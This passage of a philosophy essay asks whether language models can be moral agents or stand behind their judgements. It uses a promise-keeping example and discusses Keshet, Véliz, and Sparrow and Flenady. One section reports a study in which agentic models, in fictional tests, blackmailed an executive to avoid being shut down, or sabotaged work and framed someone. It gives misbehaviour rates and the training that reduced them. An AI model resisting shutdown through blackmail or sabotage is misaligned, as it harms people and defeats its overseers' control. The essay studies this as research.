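The kind of presentation matters, however. "Saved" and "die" direct attention to different aspects of the same outcome, and a vivid description of suffering may help a reader imagine what is at stake. Such words can mislead a person because she understands them. The labels "(A)" and "(B)" contain no information about the disease or the hostages, so understanding the story gives her no reason to respond to them. In the best direct comparison, by Cheung and colleagues, most models leaned towards "no" and people did not. This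 suggests that models have some sensitivities of their own, besides any they may have picked up from human writing.

The relative size of the effects matters more for explaining a particular verdict than whether people show the same effects. In the invented example of the burglar, making him the witness's brother lowered the probability of "report" by 10 percentage points, while moving "report" from option (A) to option (B) lowered it by 60. An explanation of why the model told one user to keep quiet would therefore have to give the order of the options as the main reason and the family relationship as a lesser one.

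## Whether a model stands behind its judgements

Standing behind a judgement means treating it as one's own and answering for it when others object. For example, a person who learned that the order of two options had decided her answer would probably reconsider it, and might withdraw it or find a better reason to keep it. Keshet argues that language models cannot stand behind their judgements, however well they write about morality.

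Suppose Hana has promised to drive her neighbour Victor to a hospital appointment on Friday. On Thursday evening her employer offers her an extra shift, and she asks a chatbot whether she may take it. The chatbot replies that she should keep her promise.

### Keshet's argument

According to Keshet, the chatbot has not taken a position on what Hana should do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
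2. Bearing commitments requires original intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack original intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. Therefore language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise is about the kind of agent others can hold responsible. If Hana takes the shift, Victor can ask her to justify it, and she can defend it or admit that it was wrong. He can also blame her if she forgets the appointment, although forgetting doesn't express a commitment. The premise is consistent with this case if it requires only that Hana can have commitments, not that everything she answers for expresses one.

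Keshet supports the second premise with the example of a promise. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands that she is committed to doing what she promised, and she can later recognise whether she has succeeded. Keshet thinks this requires mental states that mean something to the person who has them. Without this requirement, an observer could interpret a system as committed when it had not committed to anything.

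The conclusion follows from the other premises without the third, which mainly explains why randomness is irrelevant. Keshet thinks someone acts freely if she weighs competing reasons, acts on what she judges best and regards the action as hers, even if it is predictable and caused.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. For the claim about intentionality, Keshet relies on Searle, Harnad and the view that training captures only statistical regularities, so the objections to those arguments apply here too. For the claim about ownership, Keshet infers from the way models generate text that a model has no unified perspective from which it endorses or disowns what it writes. But as with commitments, a description of Hana's nerve cells would not mention ownership either, so the inference needs an account of what ownership would look like inside a system that had it.

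### Three objections and Keshet's replies

The first objection comes from Dennett's intentional stance. If people can usefully treat a system as having beliefs and desires, perhaps that is enough to make it an agent. Keshet replies that treating a system this way helps us predict it but does not show that its beliefs mean anything to the system itself. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that there is a further fact about what a system's states mean to it. Dennett doubts that there is such a fact even about people, so against him the reply assumes what is in dispute.

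Functionalists hold that a state is a belief if it has the right causal role. Keshet replies that two systems may have the same inputs and outputs even though only one has states that are meaningful to it. Functionalists can agree, because causal roles, as they understand them, include relations among internal states. A program that looked up every reply in an enormous table might produce Hana's side of a conversation without having anything like her beliefs. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic significance and authorship, which functionalists deny. To support this independently, Keshet would need a case where the whole functional organisation is present but the significance is missing. The Chinese room is supposed to be such a case, so Keshet's reply is only as strong as Searle's argument.

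Compatibilists think an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided it came about through a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern models' behaviour. But behaviour governed by correlations can also respond to reasons. In human writing, presumably, the more someone needs a promise kept, the more reluctant writers are to excuse breaking it. A model that learned this correlation might be more lenient with Hana if Victor's appointment were a haircut. It would then be responding to how badly Victor needs her to keep her promise, which bears on whether she may break it.

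Keshet's reply to compatibilists depends on facts about how models behave, though it does not beg the question. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) offers a way to establish those facts. It divides responsiveness to moral reasons into the abilities to identify morally relevant features, to treat them as reasons for or against an action, and to change one's decision when the reasons change. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. If he noticed the bystander but did not count the injury against the short path, he would show the first ability without the second. Paired stories test the third ability directly, and models have shown it unevenly, since their verdicts also shift with labels and wording.

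### When nothing is left to chance

Keshet is right that sampling an answer is not the same as choosing it. Suppose a model gives "keep your promise" a probability of 70% and "take the shift" 30%. If the random draw produces "take the shift", nothing about Hana, Victor or the model's weights explains why Hana got that answer while another user with the same question got the opposite one.

At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, and the chatbot always tells Hana to keep her promise. Keshet lists greedy decoding among the sampling strategies, but it involves no random draw, so the remarks about randomness don't apply to it. Keshet can't object that the answer was determined either, because the third premise allows free actions to be determined. Whether a model samples is therefore not evidence for or against its agency. If a chance event in Hana's brain tipped a close decision, Victor could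 still hold her to it, since she could endorse or regret it afterwards. Keshet's remaining claim is that a model never endorses anything, which would have to be true at every temperature.

Keshet extends the argument to models that reason before they answer. Some systems generate several answers and return the most frequent one. With the probabilities above, a majority of 11 independent answers would favour keeping the promise about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a single answer. The result is more stable only because a program has counted the answers, so Keshet is right not to call this deliberation.

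A single long passage of reasoning is a harder case. It might begin with Hana's need for money, then mention that Victor has no other way to reach the hospital, and finally reject taking the shift for that reason. Researchers could remove the sentence about Victor and see whether the verdict changes, or insert a bad argument near the beginning and count how often the model recovers from it. If it usually recovered, a bad start that arose by chance would seldom change the verdict. Keshet would still accurately describe each step as producing a statistically likely token, but that does not show that the reasons made no difference.

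### Whether models reconcile what they say

Keshet's last argument is that a model may write in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking one, "without any capacity to reconcile these outputs". The two statements need not conflict. Hana can believe that people ought to keep promises and also that she may break one if her child falls ill. The model contradicts itself only if it gives opposite verdicts on cases that do not differ in any relevant way.

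The claim about capacity is also empirical, and Keshet illustrates it without testing it. A fair test would show the model both statements and ask it to explain them. In Muhammad's exchange about AI companions, a model acknowledged a conflict but did not withdraw its earlier claim. This gives Keshet's view some support, though only from a single conversation.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a more basic kind of consistency. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. If O stands for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that" and ¬ for "not", two inferences are valid:

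OA ⇒ PA

¬PA ⇒ ¬OA

If an act is obligatory, then it is permitted. The contrapositive is that if an act is not permitted, then it is not obligatory, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. Most of the five models did badly on the first inference but tended to accept the contrapositive. They would agree, for example, that if it is not acceptable to lie in court then nobody is obliged to, but they often would not infer that an obligatory act is permitted. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so random sampling does not explain the inconsistency.

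The wording of the problems explains part of it. One problem asked whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered no, because "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional, and many English speakers would say the same.

Another finding casts more doubt on the view that models follow the logic of their own moral statements. Without worked examples, GPT-4o correctly answered 94% of normative problems whose content agreed with common sense, but only 72% of those whose content contradicted it, such as problems stating that parents have no obligation to care for their children. Someone who accepts an inference only when its content sounds right is not guided by the inference. But people have the same weakness, which psychologists documented long before they tested language models.

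The benchmark does not test Keshet's claim about reconciliation. In the basic version, each prompt contained one problem, so a model could not check whether its answers were consistent. The models tested (GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, two Llama 3 models and Phi-4) are also much weaker than today's best. Even getting every inference right would have shown only that a model could work out what follows from an obligation, which a logic program can do without having any obligations.

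### Training on actions and training on reasons

More recent evidence comes from attempts to change how a model behaves. In tests by Anthropic, a model working as an agent could reach its goal or avoid being replaced by doing something seriously wrong. In one fictional case, company emails showed that the man about to shut the model down was having an affair, and some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do such things. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

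| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in cases like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with responses that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

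In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only advises them, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Training on the advice nevertheless worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for misconduct in other situations. Training on test-like cases did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall.

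Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why an action is right, and that demonstrations of good conduct are often not enough. One of their comparisons supports this. They had Claude rewrite each response in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution for it. When they left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19%. But the rewriting may have changed the recommendations, tone and values in the responses as well as the reasons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. The advice data also shared a theme with the tests, because the users could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work.

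Good results on the tests also don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

### Reasons or a wider regularity

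Transfer shows that training affected more than the cases it covered, but a broad habit can transfer too. Suppose training taught a model to advise people to keep promises because others have made plans that depend on them. The model might have learned to respond to this reason, or it might only have learned to defend promises. Either would lead it to tell Hana to drive Victor to the hospital, but the two would lead to different advice in other versions of the story.

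| Version | Advice from a habit of defending promises | Advice that responds to the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Victor is relying on Hana's promise | Drive him | Drive him |
| Victor has found another lift and is happy to release her | Drive him | She may take the shift |
| Hana promised nothing, but she drives him every Friday and he is counting on her | She may take the shift | Drive him, or at least warn him in time |

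Semler describes a similar standard for moral understanding, taken from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and reason from the explanation to the verdict and back. She can also do this for similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues did not report comparisons like those in the table, so their results are consistent with either a broad habit or responsiveness to reasons.

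A model that did well on many such comparisons might still have learned only a wider regularity, much as any record of sums fits both plus and quus. But if that regularity included new cases where the reason applied and excluded those where it did not, the model would meet the compatibilist's condition, and calling what it had learned "only" a regularity would no longer identify anything it got wrong. Keshet could still object that the model did not regard the reason as binding on itself.

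Two observations by Kutasov and colleagues bear on that objection. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. And after training on documents about the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", a gap that persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. If Hana gave one answer about what she thought and another about what Hana thought, Victor would not know which to hold her to. These observations support Keshet's claim about ownership better than the facts about sampling do. However, further training might close the gap, whereas Keshet presents the lack of ownership as a consequence of how such models work.

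### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that even if a model passed all these tests, its verdict would not be testimony. They combine the widely held view that machines cannot be morally responsible with Brandom's claim that asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible. They conclude that machines cannot assert anything and that a human has to vouch for a machine's output before it can justify a belief or an action.

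Sparrow and Flenady have their own explanation of why machines cannot be responsible. To hold someone responsible, we must be able to tell remorse from irritation at being caught, and we do so partly from faces and voices. They ask what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse. They acknowledge that this explanation is controversial, but the argument about testimony depends only on the conclusion that machines are not moral agents.

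Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things illustrates the difference between reliably producing a sentence and standing behind it. Anyone who knows the parrot's record can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell. A person who says the same words also commits herself to the object being coloured and not green. Listeners can use what she says as a premise and ask her to defend it, whereas with the parrot they can use only the fact that it squawked.

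Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machine outputs in themselves give us no reason for belief or action. This seems too strong, given what they allow about the parrot. A smoke alarm asserts nothing and can't be blamed, but its noise is a good reason to leave a building. They would reply that a manufacturer or regulator has vouched for the alarm. Yet someone who found an unlabelled alarm and tested it a hundred times with real smoke would also have good reason to trust it. Sparrow and Flenady can accept this, because she would be responsible for relying on it. A machine's output can therefore be evidence even if nobody has to justify it or take the blame if it misleads.

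Moral advice is harder to test than a smoke alarm. Hana could compare the chatbot's verdicts on 100 past cases with her own considered judgements and find that they agreed on 95. But her judgement is the standard in this test, so she can't learn from it who was right about the other five. Those are the cases where a wiser friend's testimony would have helped her most.

Sparrow and Flenady say that someone else could vouch for the chatbot without being able to explain its inner workings fully, since a record of reliable outputs and a reputation for sound judgement may be enough. They compare this with common law, where later judges can overturn a precedent. A community can likewise withdraw its permission to rely on a system, so the gap can only be "plastered over". They also insist that vouching is not purely technical. An engineer might establish that a predictive policing system works reliably,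 but the engineer should not decide alone whether its outputs justify arresting people from an over-policed minority.

The person who vouches for a model's verdict also takes a risk. If the verdict turns out badly, having relied on the model may excuse her, but it does not justify the verdict. If she never had a way to check the model, it may be unfair to hold her responsible at all.

### Moral zombies and functional criteria

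In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that machines cannot be moral agents because they cannot feel. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep its promises and apologise, but would never feel pain, empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks it could do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but could not act for moral reasons. If a woman asks the zombie to get off her foot because it is hurting her, it will move, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has no idea what pain is like.

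Semler disagrees, arguing that a zombie could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. In Semler's view, this is enough to know one's obligations and how to meet them. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, so the disagreement is about beings that have never felt anything. People born without the ability to feel physical pain presumably know that they shouldn't stand on someone's foot, but their case doesn't settle the disagreement because they have other unpleasant feelings to draw on.

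Some of the behavioural differences Véliz described between people and algorithms no longer hold. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, using examples such as self-driving cars and programs that find customers for low-quality colleges. Users now change chatbots' verdicts every day by giving them reasons. Véliz could answer that this is not persuasion because the chatbot does not care about the reasons, but the argument would then depend entirely on the claim that chatbots lack feeling.

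Véliz also considers the objection that a machine which behaves just like a moral agent is one. One reply is that machines follow proxies for moral reasons, and these proxies fail in unusual cases. A robot programmed to avoid making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and its programmers could never list all the exceptions. This reply applies less clearly to models that learn from examples, although a model that learned to defend promises without responding to the reasons for keeping them would also be following a proxy. Véliz's more important worry is that blaming algorithms would let the people who design and deploy them escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it does not show that a moral agent must be able to feel.

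Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes ten functional criteria for "artificial moral agents" built on language models. They include agreement with widely shared moral norms, sensitivity to context, faithfulness to a set of values, openness to correction and the ability to handle new moral problems. A system that met them could stand in for a human in tasks such as running a driverless public bus. Despite the term, Brophy assumes that these systems have no moral agency and sets the question of responsibility aside, so one can accept both the criteria and Véliz's conclusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* offers a more cautious label, "agentic tool", for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but has no moral responsibility.

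Véliz expects substitutes for moral understanding to fail when it matters, while Brophy thinks reliable conduct with proper safeguards is enough for deployment. Brophy also accepts explanations that a system constructs after deciding, as long as people can assess them. Such an explanation may justify a verdict without showing why the model chose it.

### Relying, learning and blaming

To rely on the chatbot's verdict, Hana needs evidence that its advice is usually good in cases like hers. Functional analogues can provide some of this evidence. If researchers found that the model represents how much others depend on a promise, and that its verdict changes when that dependence ends, she would have more reason to trust its advice about Victor. She would not need to think that the chatbot believed anything or cared about him.

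Learning from the verdict takes less trust if the chatbot gives a reason. Suppose it adds that Victor may have no other way to get to the hospital. Hana can phone him and ask, and if it is true, she has a reason to keep her promise that no longer depends on the chatbot. An unsigned note could have given her the same reason. The testimony gap matters much less when she can judge the argument for herself than when she has to take the chatbot's word.

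Blame requires someone who can answer for what happened, and giving better advice would not make a chatbot able to do that. Suppose the chatbot had told Hana to take the shift, and Victor missed his treatment. He could blame Hana, who made the promise and decided to break it. He might also blame the company if it knew that its model tended to excuse broken promises and did nothing. Keshet, Véliz, and Sparrow and Flenady would all look for a responsible person in this way. But if nobody could have foreseen the bad advice, Victor might have no one to blame for it, though he could still blame Hana for breaking her promise.
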